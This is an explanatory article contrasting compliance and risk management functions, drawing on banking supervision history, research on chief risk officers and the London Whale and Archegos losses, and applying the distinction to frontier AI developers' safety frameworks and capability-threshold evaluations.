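# Compliance functions and risk management functions at AI developers

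## What do a compliance function and a risk management function each do?

A firm's compliance function is the group of staff who identify the rules the firm must follow, including its own policies, and check that it follows them. Its risk management function is the group who judge what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether the firm should accept the risk, even if no rule covers it. Large banks usually have both. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have work for both because they are subject to new laws and to safety policies they wrote themselves.

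The most developed definitions come from banking. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, defines compliance risk in its guidance *Compliance functions* (2026) as the risk that a bank will suffer sanctions, financial loss or damage to its reputation because it broke a law, rule, standard or code of conduct. The staff who manage this risk advise senior management on the rules, write manuals, train colleagues, test samples of the bank's work, and report breaches and their corrections. The committee's older wording, in Better Regulation's *Principle 9* (2015), lists internal policies alongside laws and regulations. This matters for AI developers because many of their most specific safety rules are internal policies.

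Risk management is broader than compliance. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), it covers the processes by which a bank identifies, measures, limits, mitigates and reports all its material risks. Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015) includes emerging risks, which rule-writers may not have noticed yet. Risk managers judge risks against the bank's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk it decides in advance to take in pursuit of its objectives. A bank cannot lend without taking some risk, so the risk manager's job is to say when it is taking too much.

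| | Compliance function | Risk management function |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the firm follow the rule? | Is the danger acceptable? |
| Evidence | Records: dates, logs, signatures, samples of past work | Estimates: test results, incidents, scenarios, expert opinion |
| Output | A finding of compliance or breach, with any correction needed | A judgment of the size of the risk, with advice to accept, reduce or refuse it |
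| Typical error | Passing something dangerous because it breaks no rule | Misjudging the danger when no record can expose the mistake |

Most of the other differences between the two functions follow from the evidence they work with. Compliance officers review events that have already happened and been recorded, so two of them with the same file should usually reach the same finding. Two competent risk managers with the same file can disagree, because they are estimating something that may never happen. The outcome may not show who was right, either. If a firm refuses to take a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, the disaster probably would not have happened anyway, and nobody can prove afterwards that the refusal was right.

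### Internal audit and the three lines model

Both functions can do their work badly, so firms add an internal audit function that is independent of management. Its staff report to the board and test whether the other functions work. The Basel Committee wants internal audit to review the compliance function periodically and to be separate from it, so that compliance staff never review their own work.

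The three lines model is the usual way to describe the whole arrangement. The first line consists of the teams that carry out the business and take its risks, such as lending desks at a bank or research and product teams at an AI developer. They are responsible for managing those risks day to day. The second line oversees the first, brings expertise it may lack, and has a duty to challenge what it does. The third line is internal audit, which tests the other two.

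Compliance and risk management both usually belong to the second line, because neither makes the loan or trains the model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) distinguishes them by breadth. Some second-line staff focus on a single objective, such as obeying the law or information security, while others look across all the risks of the enterprise. The lines describe roles and may not match the organization chart. In the IIA's version, one person can even hold both first-line and second-line duties. The IIA replaced this version in July 2026 with a new text in its *Statements of Position*. The core structure stayed the same, according to the summary in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

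### Independence in practice

People cannot check a business freely if its head sets their pay and can dismiss them. The Basel Committee lists safeguards for compliance staff, most of which go back to its *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005). A document sent to all staff sets out the compliance function's formal status. The head of compliance runs no business line, normally reports to senior management, and can go directly to the board when necessary. Compliance staff may talk to any employee and open any file they need. Their pay may depend on the results of the whole bank, but should not depend on those of the business line they oversee. When the head of compliance leaves, the bank tells its supervisor and board why, which makes it harder to quietly remove a head who raises unwelcome concerns.

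The chief risk officer, who heads the risk function, similarly needs stature, independence, resources and access to the board. The Basel Committee also says the board should approve the appointment of the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit and oversee their performance.

The compliance officer has the right to obtain information and report it, but not to veto a transaction. To stop one, the officer has to persuade senior management or the board. A firm can choose to grant a veto, for instance by requiring the chief risk officer's signature before any product launch. Without such a rule, even a senior officer's objection is only advice.

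The Basel Committee and the IIA disagree somewhat about how independent the second line can be. The Basel Committee describes risk management, compliance and internal audit as all having responsibilities independent from management. The IIA holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their support and challenge form part of management's decisions. The disagreement is partly about what "independent" means. Bank supervisors mainly want compliance and risk staff to be independent of the people who earn the revenue, while the IIA reserves full independence for internal audit, whose head reports to the board and is hired and fired by it. The IIA represents internal auditors and so has an interest in the distinction, but its reasoning still seems sound, since someone who helped design a safeguard is badly placed to certify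 it. Auditors likewise decline to give assurance on activities they run or recently ran.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier AI developers face some risks that banks seldom have to consider. A model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or help an attacker break into the computers that run a power grid. To find out whether a model could give such help, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure how far it gets on tasks drawn from these threats. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organization METR, counted twelve frameworks in December 2025.

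Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version then current, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer whose model reaches a threshold adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

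Safeguards seldom remove a danger entirely, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives that decision to the chief executive or someone they designate. An internal advisory group first makes a recommendation, but it cannot veto the decision.

Compliance staff also have an interest in these documents because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A promise in a company's own safety policy can therefore become a legal duty.

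The banking definitions need one adjustment before they are applied to AI developers. As the Basel Committee uses the terms, compliance risk and risk appetite mainly concern what may happen to the bank, whereas a safety framework mainly concerns harm to people outside the company, who have no part in deciding how much residual risk the company accepts.

### One release, two reviews

A hypothetical developer has a framework that requires a biology evaluation every six months and sets the threshold at 50 percent on a set of tasks that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to solve. In January the evaluation team ran the tasks and the model scored 30 percent. In March the product team gave the model new agent tools that let it search the scientific literature, run code and carry out long jobs without a person prompting each step. In May the company wants to release the model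 with the tools switched on.

The compliance officer finds in the file a dated report, the test protocol that the framework prescribes, the score, and the responsible manager's signature. The report is less than six months old, the score of 30 is below the limit of 50, and the framework has no clause about tools. She correctly reports that the release complies with the framework.

The risk manager starts from the product that customers will get in May. The January score came from testing the model without tools, and he has reason to think that tools would change it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists code execution and web search among the things that can raise a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A quick trial on a few of the tasks suggests a score between 40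 and 60 with tools, a range too wide to show which side of the threshold the model is on. He objects to the release and recommends that the company either repeat the full evaluation with the tools on or launch without them.

The two findings are compatible. She has established that the company followed its rule, and he has pointed out that the rule no longer measures the danger it was meant to. An executive would be mistaken to treat her pass as evidence that the rule still measures that danger.

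The six-month interval in the invented case has a real precedent. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through such an assessment. A model qualified after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of the effort behind a model, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and other methods of drawing out its abilities. Anthropic used calendar time for the second test because, it said, it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. Calendar time is a good proxy for capability only while capability grows at about the expected pace, and a single large improvement can make a model notably more capable well before six months have passed. The same policy let Anthropic's Responsible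 Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment at his or her discretion, so a developer with that policy could have acted on the risk manager's worry without breaking or rewriting any rule.

In the reverse case, the same developer has a small model that only transcribes speech. It has no tools, it scored close to zero on the biology tasks last autumn, and nobody has changed it since. Its next evaluation was due three weeks ago, and nobody ran it. The risk manager sees almost no danger, but the compliance officer still reports a breach, and the low danger does not invalidate her finding. If the company has published its framework under a law like California's, the missed test may be a legal problem however harmless the model is. The missed test also matters in practice, because a company that waives the test whenever its staff feel sure of the result will also waive it when they are sure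 and wrong. Withdrawing the model would be excessive, and a proportionate response would be to run the test late, record the miss and find out why nobody noticed the date.

### Where the contrast blurs

A six-month deadline is unusually easy to check, but many rules in safety frameworks require more judgment. OpenAI's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, covers a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions when the change makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". Under that rule, the compliance officer in the invented case would have had to look beyond dates and signatures and decide whether a report about a model without tools still reasonably applied to a model with them, which is very nearly the risk manager's question. Google DeepMind's framework includes the test of whether mitigations have brought the risk of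 severe harm to "an appropriate level", which cannot be determined from log files alone.

Other developers have done the opposite and turned a judgment about risk into a number. In the same survey, xAI's framework accepted deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. Anyone with the test results can check whether a model meets that threshold. But somebody had already used judgment to choose the benchmark and decide that 1 in 20 was low enough, and checking the result does not reopen either choice.

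The work of the two staffs also overlaps. The Basel Committee expects compliance staff to plan their work by risk, spending more time where a breach would do more damage. It also expects them to assess new products before launch, to ask whether the bank's procedures are appropriate, and to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. A compliance officer who took this seriously might well have asked about the tools in May. Risk managers also do some checks that resemble compliance work. A bank divides its risk appetite into numerical limits for each business line, and risk managers check whether the business lines stay within them.

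Some banks place part of the compliance function inside a risk management group. The Basel Committee allows this as long as the division of responsibilities is clear. Readers of such a group's reports will want to know whether a record or an estimate supports each finding.

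## Why did banks separate the two functions?

Banks created the two functions separately rather than dividing a single department. They hired compliance staff because the law required certain checks, and they built up risk staff because they had begun to trade products whose risks their managers could not easily see. Supervisors later wrote the separation into their guidance, but they have never required every bank to divide the work in the same way.

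### Compliance grew out of securities and money-laundering law

In the United States, much of the compliance officer's job took shape at securities firms. In 1964 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the industry, the power to punish a brokerage that failed to supervise an employee who broke the law. Congress also provided a defence for supervisors who had carried out firm procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and who had no reason to think anyone was ignoring them. Brokerages therefore had good reason to employ people to write procedures and keep proof that staff followed them. In 1988, after a run of insider-trading scandals, Congress required these firms to have written policies against the misuse of confidential information.

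Money-laundering law brought similar work into banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and the next year federal bank regulators told banks to set up compliance programs with internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a named person in charge of daily compliance. Banks therefore needed a compliance officer of some kind even if their managers thought the risk of money laundering was negligible.

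### Risk management grew out of measurement

Bankers have judged credit risk for as long as they have lent money. Risk on the trading floors of the 1980s and 1990s was harder to judge because one desk might hold bonds, another currencies, and another derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), and managers had no common measure of which desk could lose the most. Value at risk gave them one. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 percent level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The investment bank J.P. Morgan published its version, RiskMetrics, in 1994. Banks could use these figures to set a limit for each desk and track how much of it the desk was using, although the figures did not show how far losses might exceed them on the worst days.

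Banks needed someone other than the trader to measure the risk of trades. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and officials, recommended in 1993 that derivatives dealers set up market risk functions independent of trading. Two years later, Nick Leeson bankrupted the British bank Barings with losses of more than £800 million. He could hide the losses because he ran both the bank's trading in Singapore and the office that recorded and settled the trades.

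In 1996 the Basel Committee gave banks a financial reason to hire risk staff. It let them use their own value-at-risk models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses, if an independent risk control unit ran the models and reported directly to senior management. A bank's own model usually produced a lower capital requirement than the committee's standard formula, so the savings could cover the cost of the unit.

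The title of chief risk officer dates from the same years. According to most accounts, James Lam was the first to hold it, at the finance company GE Capital in 1993, though others had done parts of the job earlier under different titles.

### The Basel paper of 2005

By the early 2000s, risk managers had a common measure of risk and rules about their independence, while compliance staff worked under laws that varied by country. The Basel Committee published a draft on the compliance function in October 2003 and the final paper, *Compliance and the compliance function in banks*, on 29 April 2005.

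The Basel Committee's draft described compliance as "an independent function" that identifies, assesses, monitors and reports on compliance risk. The committee took these terms from risk management, although compliance work had developed without them. Singh (2005), in the editorial *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, objected that the draft's description suggested a single department with sole responsibility, which is not how banks normally work, because at least the legal department would also be involved. The final version starts with compliance risk and only then turns to the staff who help manage it.

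Ten principles follow. The board approves the bank's compliance policy and assesses at least once a year how well the bank manages its compliance risk. Senior management writes the policy, makes sure people follow it, and disciplines them or corrects the problem when they do not. Each year, senior management works with compliance staff to identify the main compliance risks. It also tells the board promptly about any serious failure.

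The principles on independence and internal audit contain the safeguards described in the previous section. In the principle on resources, the committee asks for enough compliance staff and says they should understand how the rules affect the bank's operations. Their responsibility is to "assist" senior management, which remains responsible for the risk. If the bank has a committee for new products, compliance staff should sit on it. They should also look for warning signs in data, such as a rise in customer complaints. The last two principles cover foreign laws and outsourcing. A bank may outsource specific tasks, but the head of compliance must still oversee them.

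The Basel Committee left each bank to decide where in the organization its compliance staff should work. It defined the compliance function simply as the staff who carry out compliance responsibilities. A large bank might place them inside its business lines, and another might have its legal department advise on the rules while a compliance department monitors whether people follow them. Some banks might prefer to put compliance inside operational risk, the group that handles losses from failed processes, people and systems, because the two are closely related. Each bank had to be able to show that its arrangement worked.

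According to the trade press report *Basel Committee releases final draft of banking compliance guide*, Arnold Schilder, the Dutch central banker who chaired the task force named in the paper, said the committee consciously chose principles over prescription. The committee also had little alternative, because its decisions have no legal force and its members come from countries with different company laws and different kinds of board. So in 2005 it insisted that compliance be independent of the people who earn the revenue, but did not insist on independence from risk management.

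### The 2015 principles

The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010 and put much more weight on how boards govern risk. Risk management and compliance now had separate principles. Principle 6 covers the risk function, two further principles cover how a bank identifies and communicates risks, and Principle 9 covers compliance.

The principles also give the chief risk officer more protection than the head of compliance had in 2005. According to the summary in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, the board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. In 2005 the committee had asked only that the board and the supervisor be informed when a head of compliance took up or left the post.

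The committee also gave the compliance function a more ambitious task. The 2015 wording, which Better Regulation reproduces, makes it responsible for "ensuring" that the bank operates with integrity and follows the rules. Two paragraphs later, the committee holds the board and management accountable for the bank's compliance. These statements are hard to reconcile, since staff who can only advise and report have little power to ensure compliance. The older word, "assist", was probably more accurate.

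The Basel Committee is now incorporating both papers into a single online text, *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026). The draft chapters *Compliance functions* and *Corporate governance* are dated January 2026. The committee took comments until June 2026 and planned to finish in the second half of the year. It says it has cut its guidance by about three quarters without adding new expectations.

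The Basel Committee's draft chapters on governance and compliance give different reporting lines for the compliance function. In the governance chapter, the function reports directly to the board "as appropriate" on how the bank is managing compliance risk. The compliance chapter keeps the 2005 rule that the function normally reports to senior management and can go to the board when necessary. A bank can satisfy both by sending routine matters to an executive and periodic reports to the board, but the committee has not settled who should supervise the head of compliance.

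### American guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Risk Management Programs and Oversight at Large Banking Organizations* (2008), a supervisory letter also known as SR 08-8, gives the most direct explanation of why compliance needs separate treatment. Numerical limits suit market and credit risk, but a bank cannot allocate a tolerance for compliance risk in the same way, partly because it has to obey the rules. For example, a bank may decide that it can afford to lose $50 million on bad loans this year, but it may not set a permitted amount of money laundering. Compliance figures are also harder to combine, since adding ten late filings to one bribe does not give a useful total.

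The Federal Reserve concluded that large banks with complicated legal obligations need a firm-wide compliance function, and it used $50 billion in assets as a rough guide to which banks those were. Like the Basel Committee, it did not prescribe a structure, but it went further on who controls compliance staff. Ideally, the central compliance function makes the final decision on compliance matters and controls the budget, pay and appointments of all compliance staff, including those who work inside a business line. If those staff also report to the head of the business, the bank needs a process for settling disputes, and either compliance or senior managers who run no business line must make the final decision.

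The letter is still in force. The Federal Reserve revised it in 2021 to reflect newer guidance on boards, and again in October 2025 to remove the references to reputational risk. The Basel definition still includes reputation, so the two authorities now describe the risk slightly differently.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, focused on risk management. After the 2008 financial crisis it began informally telling large banks that it expected more of them, and in 2014 it turned these expectations into written guidelines, the heightened standards. A covered bank needs a written risk framework with defined roles for front line units, independent risk management and internal audit. The guidelines include compliance risk among the categories the framework must cover, alongside credit, liquidity and others, but they don't give compliance a separate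 role. A bank following only these guidelines could reasonably have put its compliance staff under the chief risk officer.

The OCC now thinks it asked too much of most banks. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it criticized the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own guidelines and proposed to raise the asset threshold at which they normally apply from $50 billion to $700 billion. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports that the number of covered organizations would fall from 31 to five, while American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks* gives the drop as 38 banks to eight. The counts may differ because one covers parent companies and the other individual banks. The OCC also asked whether it should give banks more freedom to decide which unit does what. Comments closed in March 2026, and there seems to be no final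 rule yet.

A rule that two bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued in August 2026 may affect the balance between the two functions. From November 2026, examiners who want to order a bank to correct poor risk management must connect the weakness to material financial harm that has happened or could reasonably be expected. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains that they need no such connection for an actual violation of banking law, and suggests that examiners may start to present risk-management concerns as legal violations. If they do, compliance staff will become responsible for problems that risk management staff used to handle. The OCC has since proposed to distinguish "substantive" violations from "technical" ones, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices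 And MRAs* (2026), which might limit examiners' ability to do this.

### Who should the head of compliance report to?

Supervisors leave the structure open, so banks still argue about whom compliance should report to. The usual options are the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), the chief risk officer, and the chief executive, with compliance also having direct access to the board under the last option.

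One argument for putting compliance under the general counsel is expertise, because someone has to interpret the rules before anyone can check whether they are followed. Another is legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential the communications it makes to obtain legal advice. In 2014 a federal appeals court considered an internal investigation that the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root had carried out under its compliance program. The lower court had denied privilege because regulations required such investigations. The appeals court disagreed, holding that privilege applied if obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes of the investigation. The investigators did not have to be lawyers, as long as they worked at the direction of the legal department. That condition gives a company that expects lawsuits a reason to put compliance under the general counsel. However,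 privilege covers only communications, and the underlying facts remain open to discovery.

The objection to having the head of compliance report to the general counsel is that their duties conflict once something has gone wrong. The general counsel defends the company and may want to disclose as little as possible, whereas the head of compliance is supposed to report the breach and get it corrected. If compliance reports to the general counsel, the general counsel can decide what the board hears. The same conflict arises in hospitals, and the inspector general of the US health department has warned them about this arrangement since 1998.

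Placing compliance under the chief risk officer gives the board one picture of everything that could hurt the bank. The Basel Committee calls compliance a core risk management activity, and a chief risk officer who earns no revenue meets its conditions to supervise the head of compliance. Both staffs also need much of the same information about new products and failed controls. The difficulty, which the Federal Reserve identified, is that risk managers decide how much loss is acceptable, and a risk officer who applies that habit to legal duties may start to treat fines as a cost of business. Compliance may also lose out when it competes for money and attention with credit and market risk, which are easier to quantify.

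In *Compliance Risk and the Compliance Function Could Enhance Corporate Governance*, the economist Rodolfo Apreda (2007) argued for an independent reporting line for compliance. He criticized the Basel Committee for letting banks house compliance within another staff unit, which he thought would lead to "an almost fatal conflict of interest". In his scheme, the head of compliance takes important matters to the chief executive's office, but the company's statutes guarantee the right to go directly to the board whenever the head of compliance thinks it necessary. His argument is conceptual and offers no data. The chief executive is also responsible for revenue and may be the person whose conduct is in question, a problem that access to the board only partly solves.

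Whom the head of compliance reports to probably matters less than these arguments suggest. One who reports to the general counsel but can be dismissed only by the board may be freer to speak than one who reports to a chief executive who can fire her. The Federal Reserve asks who sets pay, who controls the budget and who decides a dispute, and the answers are a better guide to independence than the organization chart.

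### What separation buys and what it costs

Separating compliance from risk management has some advantages that do not depend on reporting lines. The staffs need different training, since few people are equally good at reading a sanctions regulation and finding the flaw in a credit model. Separate staffs also give the board two ways to hear bad news. And once supervisors examine compliance and risk under different principles, it is easier for a bank to have a named person answer for each.

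Conflicts of interest are a stronger argument for separating both functions from the business than for separating them from each other. The draft governance chapter gives the example of a chief risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans and may later have to criticize a loan he approved. Some banks therefore let him veto loans but not approve them. The same problem could arise between the two functions if a risk officer approved an exception to a policy and then supervised the people who check whether the exception was legitimate.

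However, compliance and risk management staff can both miss some dangers, as they did with the manipulation of Libor, the interest rate on which banks based huge numbers of loans and contracts. Until 2013, submitting a Libor rate was not a regulated activity in Britain, so compliance officers had no specific rule to check submissions against. Risk managers were measuring what the bank could lose if interest rates moved, and their models did not include the danger of a dishonest submission. The Basel Committee now lists such manipulation under conduct risk, a category that concerns both staffs.

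Testing can also leave gaps. The Federal Reserve found that when only internal audit tests compliance, auditors may test a high-risk item too rarely because it belongs to a broad unit they have rated low-risk overall. It therefore encourages compliance staff to run their own tests. This adds to the duplication, because a trading desk may then answer similar questions from compliance, risk and audit in the same quarter. When the OCC proposed relaxing its standards, it counted employees' time among the burdens and hoped they would spend more of it carrying out the bank's strategy.

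Rivalry is harder to document. Apreda expected auditors and heads of risk management to contest the new compliance function's territory, because its work overlapped with theirs. He proposed that compliance focus on preventing breaches, while auditors look for mistakes after the event. This distinguishes compliance from audit but does less to distinguish it from risk management, which also deals with events that have not happened yet. The more practical remedy in the 2005 paper is to write down who does what and require the departments to exchange information.

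Small firms may not be able to afford two separate functions. The Basel Committee prefers compliance staff to do only compliance work, but it accepts that in a small bank they may have other duties, as long as these do not conflict with their compliance work.

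## Did separate risk functions make banks safer?

American banks with strong risk functions suffered smaller extreme losses before and during the 2008 financial crisis than similar banks with weak ones, but it is much less certain that the risk staff caused the difference. When Congress later forced banks to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers, the banks that had to change became no safer on average. In three well-documented disasters since the crisis, risk staff or their models detected the danger well before the loss.

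### Strong risk functions and extreme losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used the companies' filings to build an index of how much power each company gave its risk function. Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer held executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

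They compared this index with tail risk, measured as a bank's average stock-market loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). This loss averaged 4.7 percent. Between 1995 and 2010, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4 percent lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the figure was 13.2 percent, equivalent to an average loss of about 4.1 percent instead of 4.7 percent. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

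A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire strong risk staff, even if the staff did little to reduce its risks. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of any permanent caution, but a bank might still cut its risks and promote its risk officer after the same bad year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that these changes could affect the bank's later losses only through its own risk function. The association remained, although banks of similar size may also share markets and regulators, which could affect their losses directly.

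Another result from the same study makes it less convincing that strong risk functions made banks safer. Banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. If a bad year did not change these banks, their appetite for risk probably shaped their risk functions more than the reverse.

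### Who the chief risk officer answers to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied reporting lines using 2006 data on 372 American banks and the banks' results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity than the others, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. A dedicated risk committee made no clear difference.

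This supports the safeguard that bank supervisors recommend, but the evidence is limited. Only 49 of the 372 banks reported a chief risk officer on the executive board, so comparisons between reporting lines probably rest on far fewer banks than the full sample. The results also cover only one crash. A bank that had passed up profitable risks for years would look prudent during those eighteen months, but its shareholders might have judged it differently in 2006.

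### Chief risk officers and derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which a University of Toronto news article describes, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. They found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators had hoped these officers would limit.

The three sociologists propose two explanations. The first is that risk officers won influence by promising to maximize "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. An officer with this aim sees any unused part of a risk limit as waste. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The second explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer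 to behave less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had a senior officer for risk, other managers may have felt less need to police themselves.

Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves, so holding more of them does not necessarily mean losing more money. The association between having a chief risk officer and holding more derivatives is also harder to explain than to establish, because a bank planning to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire a chief risk officer first.

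### What happened when Congress required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these functions with banks that already had them. If the requirement reduced risk, risk should have fallen further in the first group. The paper also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should otherwise have been similar.

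The economists found no reduction in risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes their updated results, which come from 120 versions of the analysis on data from 2005 to 2018. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of the versions, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the other 83 percent. Chance alone could easily produce the 3 percent. The 14 percent is more striking, but the versions reuse the same banks, so they are not 120 independent pieces of evidence. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to run the second comparison for chief risk officers, so that finding is weaker than the one about committees.

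### How the results fit together

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks had a chief risk officer in 81 percent of the yearly observations, but the officer held executive rank in only 40 percent and was among the five best-paid executives in 21 percent. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer. Having one therefore cannot explain why some of these banks did better than others in the crisis, though the officer's power might.

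The finding about derivatives also fits with Ellul and Yerramilli's results. They found that banks with stronger risk functions had larger derivatives trading operations, and they took this to mean that banks facing more risk build stronger controls. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think the influence runs the other way. Both could be right, since chief risk officers did not all do the same job. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some whose departments wanted to have an expert voice in major decisions and others who wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged its performance. A count of job titles does not distinguish between them.

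Banks' motives for creating the function may matter too. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that were legally required to set up a risk committee. Banks that had already chosen to have one had lower tail risk but more volatile share prices overall, and the results were better when committee members had expertise in risk. The banks forced to create committees may have ignored them, or may have been simpler and never needed them. In interviews, the chairs of 14 bank risk committees described active oversight but said regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time.

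None of this research tests whether compliance and risk management should be separate. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Ellul and Yerramilli's index even counts a chief compliance officer with enterprise-wide responsibility as a chief risk officer. The research supports giving risk staff rank, expertise and access to the board, but offers little support for merely creating the post of chief risk officer.

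### JPMorgan and the London Whale

Case studies can show what the statistics leave out, such as who knew about a danger and what they did next. In early 2012, traders in the London office of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, tripled a portfolio of credit derivatives from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. Other traders had nicknamed one trader in the office the London Whale because his positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the loss in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), and a task force of the bank's managers published its own report the same year.

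JPMorgan set several limits on the office's risk, including one on value at risk. The office broke its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. When the portfolio helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit in January, the chief executive and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the limit. A few days later the office adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk by about half. The task force found that one of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have used their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

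The risk staff also had a much better warning in late February, when another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss. The office's senior market risk officer dismissed the figures as "garbage". The risk team was badly placed to challenge the traders anyway, because it was understaffed, according to the task force, and its new head was still learning the job as the positions grew.

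The head of the investment office could have stopped the trading at any time but did so only on 23 March, when the positions were already too large to sell cheaply. The bank's chief risk officer and chief executive could have insisted that it stop in January. The fault was partly that the office repeatedly exceeded its limits and partly that nobody acted on a judgment about the risk. But the new model brought the office back under its value-at-risk limit without making the portfolio safer, so a compliance officer who checked only that limit in February would have found nothing wrong.

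### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang. It used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own, to make very large bets on a handful of companies. Credit Suisse sold it many of these swaps and held some of its money as margin, a deposit against losses. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in less than $20 million in revenue the year before. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why, and published the firm's report that July.

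Credit Suisse, too, had set the main rules itself. It limited its potential exposure to Archegos to $20 million, and by the summer of 2020 the measured exposure was more than ten times that limit. The bank had also cut the margin on Archegos's swaps in 2019, from between 15 and 25 percent to a flat 7.5 percent. Its contract allowed it to demand more margin at three days' notice.

Risk analysts at Credit Suisse saw and reported the breaches. A committee of senior business and risk managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 and asked for better margin terms, but it set no firm deadline and did not discuss the client again until March 2021. In the meantime, the business side negotiated politely while Archegos postponed calls with the bank. In the weeks before the default, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion because Archegos's swaps had gained value.

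The managers of the business could have demanded more margin, and the senior risk managers could have taken the dispute to the bank's top executives. Paul, Weiss found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff, and concluded that the bank had the controls it needed but failed to act on them. Of the three disasters, this is the clearest example of a failure to act on a judgment, though the bank also broke its own limits. Regulators took a harsher view in 2023, two years after the losses, when the Swiss authority FINMA found that Credit Suisse had seriously violated financial market law. That finding made the risk management failure a compliance matter too.

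Credit Suisse put risk and compliance under a single executive in 2020 and separated them again after the loss. The merger probably explains little of the loss, because the warnings didn't get past managers below her.

### Silicon Valley Bank

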